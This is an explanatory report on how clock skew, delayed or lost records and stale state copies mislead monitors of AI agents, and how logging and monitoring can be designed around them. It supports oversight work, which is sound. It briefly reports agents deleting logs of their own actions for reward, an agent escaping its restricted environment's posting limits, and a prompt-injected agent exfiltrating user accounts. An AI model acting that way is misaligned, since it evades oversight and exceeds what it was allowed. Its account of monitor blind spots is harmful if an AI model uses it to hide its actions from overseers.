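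An investigator who is free to choose any offset can make real misbehavior look proper. If an agent always pays 20 seconds before approval, adding 20 seconds to its payment timestamps makes every payment look proper. Suppose instead that each wrong offset has an independent 10% chance of making a particular breach look proper. An investigator who tries 20 wrong offsets then has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does. Approvals that expire limit which offsets fit, because too large an offset will move some payments past the end of their approval.

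Hoffmann, Rosenbaum and Yoshida (2013), in *Estimation of the lead-lag parameter from non-synchronous data*, use a more disciplined version for prices. They set the largest allowed shift and a list of shifts to try in advance, calculate a Hayashi-Yoshida sum at each, and choose the shift with the strongest connection. An investigator could do the same with ordinary records, leaving out the disputed ones. The chosen shift may still reflect a real delay rather than a clock error. For example, an agent that reliably pays ten seconds after approval produces a ten-second shift even when every clock is right.

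It's safer to get the offset from events that both logs contain. In the earlier example, the harness sent "close ticket" and "pay" in parallel. By its own clock, the harness sent the payment call at 201 ms and received the reply at 290 ms. The payment service logged the call's arrival at 121 ms and both the payment and its reply at 180 ms. The call can't arrive before the harness sends it, so the service's clock is at least 80 ms behind the harness's. It's at most 110 ms behind, because the reply can't arrive before the service sends it. The same reasoning puts the ticket system's clock 90 to 120 ms ahead of the harness's.

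The investigator should therefore shift the payment log later relative to the ticket log, trying only offsets from 170 to 230 ms. The logs show the payment 150 ms before the closing, so every offset in that range puts it 20 to 80 ms after, which means the breach was real. The messages and the general limit on clock skew were not enough to determine this order, but the time each service spent on its call, measured on its own clock, is enough.

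Forensic investigators use a related method on seized computers. In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) define a time anchor as a record linked to both a local timestamp and one from a reliable outside source. They set a test computer's clock back by about three hours and ran a Google search. The browser's records also contained the web servers' times, which revealed an error of about 2 hours 55 minutes.

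Anchors can also mislead. On a second computer with a correct clock, reopening the search page produced a new local time but kept the old server time, so the clock seemed to be 49 minutes wrong. Even two good anchors don't prove that the clock was right between them, because somebody could have changed it and changed it back. Vanini and colleagues recommend using several independent anchors and searching for anomalies, such as one in their tests where the browser dated record 117 at 16:55:34 and record 118 at 13:21:29.

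### Insert test events

An investigator can also create harmless events at known times. For example, a supervisor approves a dummy ticket at 12:00:00, and a script sends a test refund at 12:00:10. The records' arrival times show the delay, and any missing records show the loss. If the monitor flags proper test refunds about as often as it flags the agent's, an artifact is more likely. If it handles hundreds of them correctly, an alert about the agent deserves more attention. It also helps to include some deliberate breaches on dummy tickets, because a monitor that never flags anything would handle every proper refund correctly.

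If all 300 test records arrive, the investigator can be 95% confident that the loss rate under those conditions is below 1%. With only ten test records, all of them arriving would show with the same confidence only that the loss rate is below 26%.

Test events need to follow the same route as the agent's records, at busy times as well as quiet ones. Tests on a quiet Sunday reveal little about a log that fails under load, and tests the day after Cloudflare's 3.5-hour outage would have found nothing wrong. A single test can also miss an intermittent fault like the one in Copilot Studio's log. The best evidence comes from test events that were already running on the day of the alert. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Help Net Security) reports that the US cybersecurity agency's 2026 guidance tells organizations to ask whether they could detect a degraded log.

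### Calculate the delay an innocent explanation needs

The required-gap calculation that economists used on stale prices can also test a single alert. Suppose the agent pays at 12:00:20. Copies of the ticket from 12:01:00, 12:02:00 and 12:03:00 read "not approved", and the 12:04:00 copy reads "approved". If the approval actually came before the payment, the copies or the clocks must be off by at least 2 minutes 40 seconds. If none of 1,000 test records took longer than 8 seconds to appear in the copies, and the clocks agree to within a second, a timing artifact is a very weak explanation for the alert.

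One innocent explanation involves no delay. A supervisor could have approved the ticket at 12:00:10, withdrawn the approval at 12:00:45 and restored it at 12:03:30, which would have produced the same copies. The investigator should ask the supervisor whether this happened before relying on the calculation.

If the required delay had been four seconds, a late record could have caused the alert, but that wouldn't prove it did. The comparison should also use the longest measured delays, not the average. Even if no delay in 1,000 tests exceeded 8 seconds, 0.3% of records could still have longer delays, which would be 30 cases in 10,000 refunds. An investigator who picks the worst alert of the month may well be looking at one of those cases.

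Vanini and colleagues describe a murder trial that depended partly on whether a device's clock was right. Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, at around 9:05 one morning in 2015, but her Fitbit activity tracker recorded movement until 10:05. The defense argued that the Fitbit took its time from the device it synchronized with, which could be inaccurate. For Dabate's account to be true, the clock would have had to be off by about an hour. The prosecution's expert thought this very unlikely, and the jury convicted him in 2022. Connie's phone also showed Facebook activity at about 9:40, so its clock would have had to be off by at least 35 minutes. However, if the Fitbit took its time from that phone, a single wrong clock could explain both records.

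### Find a source with its own clock and its own route

A second source is most useful when the suspected fault couldn't have affected it. For a refund, that might be the bank's statement or the supervisor's email approving the payment. An independently dated approval from before the payment makes an artifact more likely. Misbehavior is more likely if the second source also dates the approval after the payment, or lacks an approval it should contain.

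An investigator can also use two overlapping sources to estimate how many records are missing from both, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the agent's log contains 80 payments, the bank's statement contains 70, and 56 appear in both. The log contains 80% of the bank's payments (56 of 70), so its 80 payments are probably about 80% of the total, which makes the total about 100. Together the two sources contain 94 different payments, so about six are missing from both. This works only if the two sources lose records independently.

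In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested this by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents. Two activity logs passed through separate relay programs, and in the main test Theodoro shut both relays down together for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of the actions appeared in no record. With only the two activity logs, the 95% confidence interval contained the true count in just 10 of 277 runs. The outage had removed many of the same actions from both logs, so the logs agreed and looked nearly complete. When Theodoro added a record of the systems' final state, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs.

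Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems such as late calls and a stopped driver program. Counting all of those as failures gives 269 of 300, or 90%. The result also comes from a single test setup, and its final-state record can't show an action that a later one overwrote or undid.

Exact identifiers also matter here, because two $40 refunds on the same day are easy to mistake for each other. In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching records by the action they described instead of by an exact identifier reduced the intervals' success rate from 95% to 40%.

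### When the records can't settle it

Sometimes the deciding evidence doesn't exist, as in case A if the ticket system keeps only minute-by-minute copies. The right verdict is then "undecided", with a note of which missing record would have settled the question.

Record loss is harder to recognize when it depends on what the agent was doing. Suppose 20 payments in one busy minute have no approval records. The burst of work may have overloaded the logging system, or the agent may have skipped the approvals to get through the work. The records are the same either way, and tests in a quiet minute can't distinguish the two. Theodoro simulated a milder version, in which the logs lost records a fifth more often for actions that left no trace in the final state than for other actions. The 95% interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. Theodoro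 concludes that an investigator has to check the system's design for this kind of loss, because the estimate can't reveal it.

An agent may also create a gap in the log deliberately. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted records of their own actions when this increased their reward, sometimes without being told to. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that the logging system failed.

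Investigators may fill a gap in the evidence with a plausible guess. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave language models the saved logs of agents working in a simulated bank and asked which earlier record an agent had cited for a detail such as an account number. In 28 cases, the researchers withheld the table linking the agent's citation labels to the records, which was needed to answer. One model, Sonnet, made an unsupported claim about the source in 26 of the 28. It was right in 22 of them, so anyone scoring only the answers would have thought it did well. Yun and colleagues instead give credit for declining to answer when the evidence is missing.

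Undecided cases may be common. In the larger set of runs from which Yun and colleagues drew their logs, fixed rules about what the agent had permission to do left 277 of 694 runs unresolved. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) tried to reconstruct three public incidents involving coding agents and scored the evidence at 57% complete. In all three, the agent's permissions could not be recovered. Better clocks wouldn't help in those cases, because investigators would still not know what permissions to compare the agent's actions with.

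### Which records investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep. The list covers the causes of incidents in general, but most of it is useful in a dispute about timing.

| Record | Use in a timing dispute |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the model and every other component | Shows which version of the ticket the agent read |
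| Timestamps and identifiers for the session and component | Links records of the same action |
| The tool's state before, during and after the agent used it | Can show whether the ticket was approved at the time of payment |
| Errors during the tool call | Can show that a requested change never took effect |
| Software versions and change logs | Shows whether the alerts began after an update |

The tests above also need arrival times, measured clock offsets and counts of lost records, which aren't on the list.

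Companies may delete these records before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. The researchers suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work such as handling money.

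The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, points out that a slow attack could go unnoticed for longer than that. The paper also notes that the Act doesn't specify what a log must contain about tool calls, and it lists delays and inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting incidents. It reports that the postponement the European Commission proposed in 2025 has gone ahead, so the requirements for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

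Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, gives American federal agencies firmer instructions. They must synchronize their clocks to a traceable source, keep logs searchable for six months and be able to retrieve them for a year. After a suspected break-in, they must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request. But the memo sets no numerical limit on clock error and doesn't cover private companies. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries released guidance on AI agents. According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, it warns that incomplete logs of agents' decisions, tool use and data access make it harder to respond to incidents.

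What the records can prove also depends on who holds them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that each company involved in a deployment may hold only part of the trace. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew may keep it honestly, but a flight recorder is stronger evidence because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator controls its opening. The same concern applies to refund logs, since an operator facing a complaint has a reason to blame its clock.

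### Weighing the two mistakes

An investigator can dismiss a real breach as a logging fault, or wrongly accuse an agent or a person because of such a fault. The amount of evidence needed depends on what action the finding will lead to.

In the earlier example, only one alert in 112 was real. Suppose a required-delay check keeps every real breach and clears 99% of the false alarms. It would leave the real alert and about 1.1 false ones, so each remaining alert would have a 47% chance of being real. If a second, independent test clears 90% of the remaining false alarms, that chance rises to 90%. A second test that relies on the same clock may barely raise it.

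A 47% chance of a breach is easily enough to pause the agent's payments, but not enough to accuse the supervisor of approving refunds afterwards to cover for the agent. If missing a breach is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, pausing makes sense at anything above 2%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as failing to make a true one, the investigator should wait for 90% before accusing the supervisor. Waiting is much safer once the payments have stopped, as long as somebody also stops the routine deletion of logs.

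Dismissing an alert deserves similar care, because people rarely look at a closed case again. In the closing note, the investigator should name the fault, the evidence for it and the other records it should have affected. If the investigator blames a payment clock that was 15 seconds slow, every payment from that machine in the same period should have a timestamp 15 seconds early. If only the disputed payment does, the investigator should reopen the case.

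## How can logging and monitoring be designed to avoid these errors?

Investigators have to do much of their detective work only because the logs lack simple details, such as an identifier or a version number. A company can add these before it deploys an agent. Each addition fixes some faults but not others, and most have drawbacks.

### Shared identifiers

The easiest improvement is probably to match records by a shared identifier instead of by time. The harness gives each refund an identifier, writes it in the transcript and the tool call, and sends it to the payment service to store. The monitor can then match all three records even if one arrives an hour late or uses the wrong time zone, and it can distinguish between two $40 refunds.

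Each attempt at a refund needs two identifiers: one for the refund, which stays the same across retries, and one for the attempt, which changes. The monitor can then recognize two attempts at one refund, and the payment service can use the refund's identifier to ignore the second attempt.

An identifier can also prove which event came first. Suppose the ticket system creates a random code for each approval, and the agent must include that code in its payment request. Nobody can send a code before it exists, so a payment with a valid code came after its approval, regardless of the clock times. This is Lamport's happened-before order, and it holds even if a supervisor reads the code aloud to a colleague. But the code doesn't show that the approval was still in force when the agent paid.

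However, every program along the way has to pass the identifier on. If a refund goes through five programs and each passes the identifier on 98% of the time, about one refund in ten loses it.

### Linking model output to system events

Many programs that an agent runs, such as compilers and schedulers, have no place for an identifier. AgentSight and AgentLoupe avoid this problem by recording from the operating system, which requires no changes to the agent's code. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the system's core. Both tools read the agent's messages to and from the model at the functions that encrypt and decrypt them, and they also record events such as a process starting or connecting to a network.

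As described earlier, AgentSight infers the links from clues such as timing. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and its second model classified this as an attack with high confidence.

When the agent sends the model a new prompt, AgentLoupe instead attaches a numbered label to the part of the program that sent it. Any process started from there inherits the number. If one of those processes writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file, and any program that later opens or runs the file also receives the number. This means the agent's script still carries the number when cron runs it an hour later. Each new prompt gets a new number with a reference to the old one, so a single poisoned file doesn't merge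 every later session into one case.

Both teams timed Claude Code on three similar tasks, with and without recording.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% slower | 4.5% slower | 4.5% slower |
| Writing code | 4.9% slower | 2.5% slower | 8.0% slower |
| Compiling software | 0.4% slower | 1.7% slower | 7.7% slower |

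These figures are averages of only three runs in the first column and five in the others. When Bao and colleagues switched off AgentLoupe's labeling but left its recording on, compiling was 0.1% faster than with no recording, so differences of a percent or so are probably noise. Labeling seems to account for most of AgentLoupe's extra overhead in the last two tasks.

Neither team measured how many links its tool misses or gets wrong. AgentSight probably misses mostly slow effects. AgentLoupe could also wrongly link the agent to unrelated activity if a label spreads through widely shared files. Its labels are stored inside one computer's operating system, so they presumably don't reach a payment service on another machine. The refund agent would still need to put an identifier in its payment request.

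### Requests and results

A record made when a tool call starts shows only what the agent asked for. Khan and Kumar K S therefore label each change "proposed" at first. When the matching completion arrives, the label becomes "acknowledged" if the call succeeded or "rejected" if it failed. If no completion arrives within a set period or before the session ends, the label becomes "timed out". Soei counts only acknowledged changes as real, which keeps the 40 unconfirmed edits mentioned earlier from looking complete. Khan and Kumar K S say this adds essentially no overhead, since the agent's log already has an identifier that pairs the start of each call with its end.

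A payment can go through even though the record reads "timed out", because the reply can get lost after the payment service has paid. The monitor should treat the outcome as unknown and check with the service. An acknowledgement can also come before any money moves, so the service should send another record once the payment goes through. A monitor meant to stop payments has to act on the proposal, because by the time of the acknowledgement it is too late.

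### State versions

In both refund cases, the monitor went wrong because it compared the payment with an old copy of the ticket. It wouldn't need that copy if the payment record included the ticket's state. Suppose the ticket system numbers every version of a ticket, and the payment service looks up the current version just before it pays and stores the version number and approval status with the payment. The record then reads "version 2, approved" in case A and "version 2, not approved" in case B. The monitor can clear the first payment and flag the second without comparing timestamps.

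The harness should also store the version that the agent read, because it shows which kind of breach occurred and therefore which fix is needed. If the agent in case B read version 1, before the supervisor withdrew the approval, it acted on stale information. If it read version 2, it paid despite being told that there was no approval.

The lookup adds a step to every payment, and payments stop whenever the ticket system is down. A supervisor could also withdraw the approval between the lookup and the payment. The ticket system can prevent this by locking the ticket until the payment goes through, which makes the supervisor wait briefly.

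Files often have no version numbers. Khan and Kumar K S propose identifying each version by a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents, though their prototype doesn't do this yet. Digests work less well for settings. If the agent turns the fraud check off and on again, the settings end up with the same digest as before, while a counter that goes up with every change would be two higher.

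### Changes logged as they happen

A counter in a once-a-minute copy shows that something changed, but not what or when. To record those details, the system has to log each change as it happens, with its time, new value and version number. The six seconds without a fraud check then produce two records, one for each change, and the copying interval no longer affects how many breaches the monitor misses.

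Logging changes can take less storage than copying the full state at regular intervals. A company that copies 10,000 open tickets every minute stores 14.4 million ticket states a day. If each ticket changes three times a day, a log of the changes has only 30,000 records a day. Copying takes less storage for values that change constantly, such as a processor's temperature.

One advantage of copies is that each new one corrects whatever the monitor missed before. If a change record gets lost, the monitor has the wrong state until the ticket changes again, which may never happen. Version numbers reveal some losses, because a monitor that receives version 7 and then version 9 can detect that version 8 is missing. They don't reveal the loss of the latest change, so a full copy every hour or so is still useful. The system should also save each change and its log record in a single step, so that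 a crash can't leave one without the other.

### Event time and watermarks

Even well-designed records can arrive late. Developers of stream processors, programs that calculate results from records as they come in, have worked on this problem for decades. According to *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020), early systems held records back and sorted them before using them. Later systems processed records in any order and tracked how complete the input was, or corrected earlier results when late records arrived. Modern systems refine and often combine these methods.

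In *The Dataflow Model*, Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues (2015) at Google set out an influential way to group records by event time even when they arrive out of order. They criticized earlier systems for treating input as "something which will at some point become complete" (quoted in Little's slides, also titled *The Dataflow Model*). *One SQL to Rule Them All* (2019) reports that two open-source systems, Beam and Flink, adopted the model.

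These systems use a watermark, an estimate that all records up to a given event time have arrived. A simple formula is

watermark = latest event time received − allowance for delay

If the allowance is 15 seconds, a ticket record from 12:00:40 moves the watermark to 12:00:25. The watermark is an estimate and can be wrong, so operators also set an allowed lateness, the extra time during which the system still accepts late records. After that, the result is final, according to *Aion* (2020).

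*Can Large Language Models Reason about Event-Time Stream-Processing Semantics?* (Wang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds up values in ten-second windows, with no allowance for delay and no allowed lateness. The values 1, 2 and 9 arrive in that order, but their event times are 0, 12 and 3 seconds. The second value moves the watermark to 12 seconds, so the first window closes with a total of 1. The 9 belongs in that window but arrives after it closes, so the program drops it. If the values were refunds in thousands of dollars and the limit were 5 per window, the monitor would miss a breach. An allowed lateness of three seconds would have kept the window open and given the correct total of 10.

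*The Computer System Trail* (2026) shows the same problem in Flink and in Spark, another widely used stream processor. Both ignore events they classify as late. A monitor should at least keep these events and report how many there are.

The formula also works only if new records keep coming. If nobody changes a ticket for an hour, the watermark stops for an hour and the monitor can't judge any payment made in that time. The ticket system can prevent this with heartbeats, small records sent every few seconds that contain only the current time. Heartbeats also help the monitor distinguish an idle ticket system from a broken one.

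A fast clock can do more damage. If one ticket record arrives at noon with a timestamp of 1 p.m., the watermark jumps almost an hour ahead. Watermarks never move backwards, so the monitor would treat nearly every correct record for the next hour as late. The monitor should therefore set aside any record with a timestamp well ahead of the monitor's own clock.

Many agent monitors are language models, which may not be able to apply these rules reliably. Wang, Zheng and Zhang gave five models 600 problems like the one above, with at most eight events each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 85% exactly right, but no other model got more than 48%, even when told to reason step by step. Most of the models did much better on problems without late records. Telling GPT-4o the watermark after every event raised its score only from 20% to 21%. The tests date from June 2026, and newer models would probably do better.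 But a short ordinary program can apply the rules exactly with almost no computation, so it makes sense to have one sort out the timing before a language model reads the records.

### Verdicts that can change

A monitor that can only report "violation" or "no violation" will sometimes report one without enough evidence, so it should also be able to report "not yet known" and revise its result later. In the next example, the agent pays at 12:00:20. The ticket system sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, and each heartbeat takes one second to arrive. The monitor allows 15 seconds for delay, plus an allowed lateness of five minutes.

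| Time at the monitor | What arrives | Ticket watermark | Verdict on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:21 | Payment record, and heartbeat from 12:00:20 | 12:00:05 | Not yet known |
| 12:00:25 | Approval from 12:00:10 | 12:00:05 | Not yet known |
| 12:00:31 | Heartbeat from 12:00:30 | 12:00:15 | Not yet known |
| 12:00:41 | Heartbeat from 12:00:40 | 12:00:25 | No violation |
| 12:02:00 | Withdrawal of approval from 12:00:15 | 12:01:35 | Violation |

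The monitor has the approval by 12:00:25, but it can't clear the payment until the watermark has passed the time of the payment, because a withdrawal could still arrive. When a withdrawal arrives more than a minute later, the monitor reverses its verdict. The verdict becomes final once the watermark reaches 12:05:20.

Under some rules, the monitor can decide sooner. If supervisors can't withdraw an approval, the monitor can clear the payment as soon as the approval record arrives. If the company allows only one refund per ticket, two completed payments with different refund identifiers for the same ticket prove a violation immediately, because no later record can change that result.

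The monitor should log each new verdict without deleting the old one, since somebody may already have paused the agent because of it. It also has to keep the underlying records in case it needs to revise a verdict. Khan and Kumar K S designed Soei to save the evidence before drawing conclusions, so they can apply better rules to the same records later. Soei's log of all 45 sessions took up 15 MB, a fifth the size of the raw transcripts, partly because it leaves out the content of messages and files.

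"Not yet known" verdicts need a time limit, because otherwise an agent could avoid judgment by blocking the records. For example, if the monitor still can't judge a payment after ten minutes, it should raise an alert for missing evidence, distinct from an alert for a breach.

### How long should the monitor wait?

*The Dataflow Model* argues that nobody can fully optimize correctness, latency and cost together. Waiting longer gives the monitor more complete records, but also gives a misbehaving agent more time to do harm.

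If the delays of approval records follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m*, the share that has arrived after a wait of *w* is 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*). The table assumes a mean delay of one minute, an agent that makes two payments a minute, and approvals made just before their payments.

| Wait | Approval records that have arrived | False alarms per 10,000 proper refunds | Further payments during the wait |
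|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 63% | 3,679 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 498 | 6 |
| 4.6 minutes | 99% | About 100 | 9 |
| 9.2 minutes | 99.99% | 1 | 18 |

Each extra 2.3 minutes of waiting cuts false alarms by a factor of ten. In the earlier example, with one breach in 10,000 actions, the monitor would have to wait 9.3 minutes for half of its alerts to be real.

Real delays probably have a longer tail. If 1% of records sit on laptops that are offline for hours, even the 9.2-minute wait captures only 99% of them, and waiting a few more minutes would make almost no difference. Operators should therefore set the wait from measured delays rather than a formula.

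The right wait also depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the fraction of payments that are breaches, *F* the cost of reviewing a false alarm, and *H* the damage per minute until the monitor flags a breach. With exponential delays, the total expected cost is lowest at

*w* = *m* × ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pHm*)]

If the result is negative, the monitor shouldn't wait. With one breach in 10,000, $5 per false alarm and damage of $80 a minute (two $40 refunds), the best wait is 6.4 minutes. If the damage is $100,000 a minute, the best wait is zero. But a monitor that judges immediately would flag almost every proper payment, so when damage is that high, it is better to delay the payment.

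OpenAI has moved toward faster intervention. In March 2026, its monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. Reviewing sessions only after they end is of limited use when a session lasts for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only to OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews sessions while they run and can pause them. Users can resume a session if the monitor was wrong to pause it.

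A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more figures. Fast classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough reviewers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed that the problem is real.

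A pause could therefore come an hour after the first sign of trouble, and longer after the action itself. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion's busiest day, agents could take about 320 more actions in that hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers of review, followed by a human response.

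### Which actions should wait for a verdict?

Making every action wait would be far too slow. A three-minute wait for each of the 20,577 tool executions in the Soei study would have added 43 days. A half-second check on each would have added less than three hours, but it could have used only the records that had already arrived.

It makes more sense to delay only actions that are rare, hard to undo and potentially very harmful, such as a large payment or the deletion of a backup. Turning off the fraud check also warrants a delay, as does any change to the logging system, because such a change could hide what the agent does next. Reading a file usually doesn't, unless the file contains something like a password. Claude Code's auto mode already works somewhat like this.

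The agent can often keep working while its action is on hold. The payment service could hold each refund for five minutes and cancel it if the monitor finds a violation. Few customers would notice, since refunds often take days to reach a bank account. This works less well if the agent needs the result for its next step, as when a coding agent must install a package before running a test.

For a rule that depends on a single system, a live check such as the ticket version lookup is better than waiting for logs. A limit on total refunds across several payment services is harder to check this way, because no single service has the full count.

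The company also has to decide what happens if the check itself fails. It could let small refunds through and review them later, but hold large ones until the check is working again.
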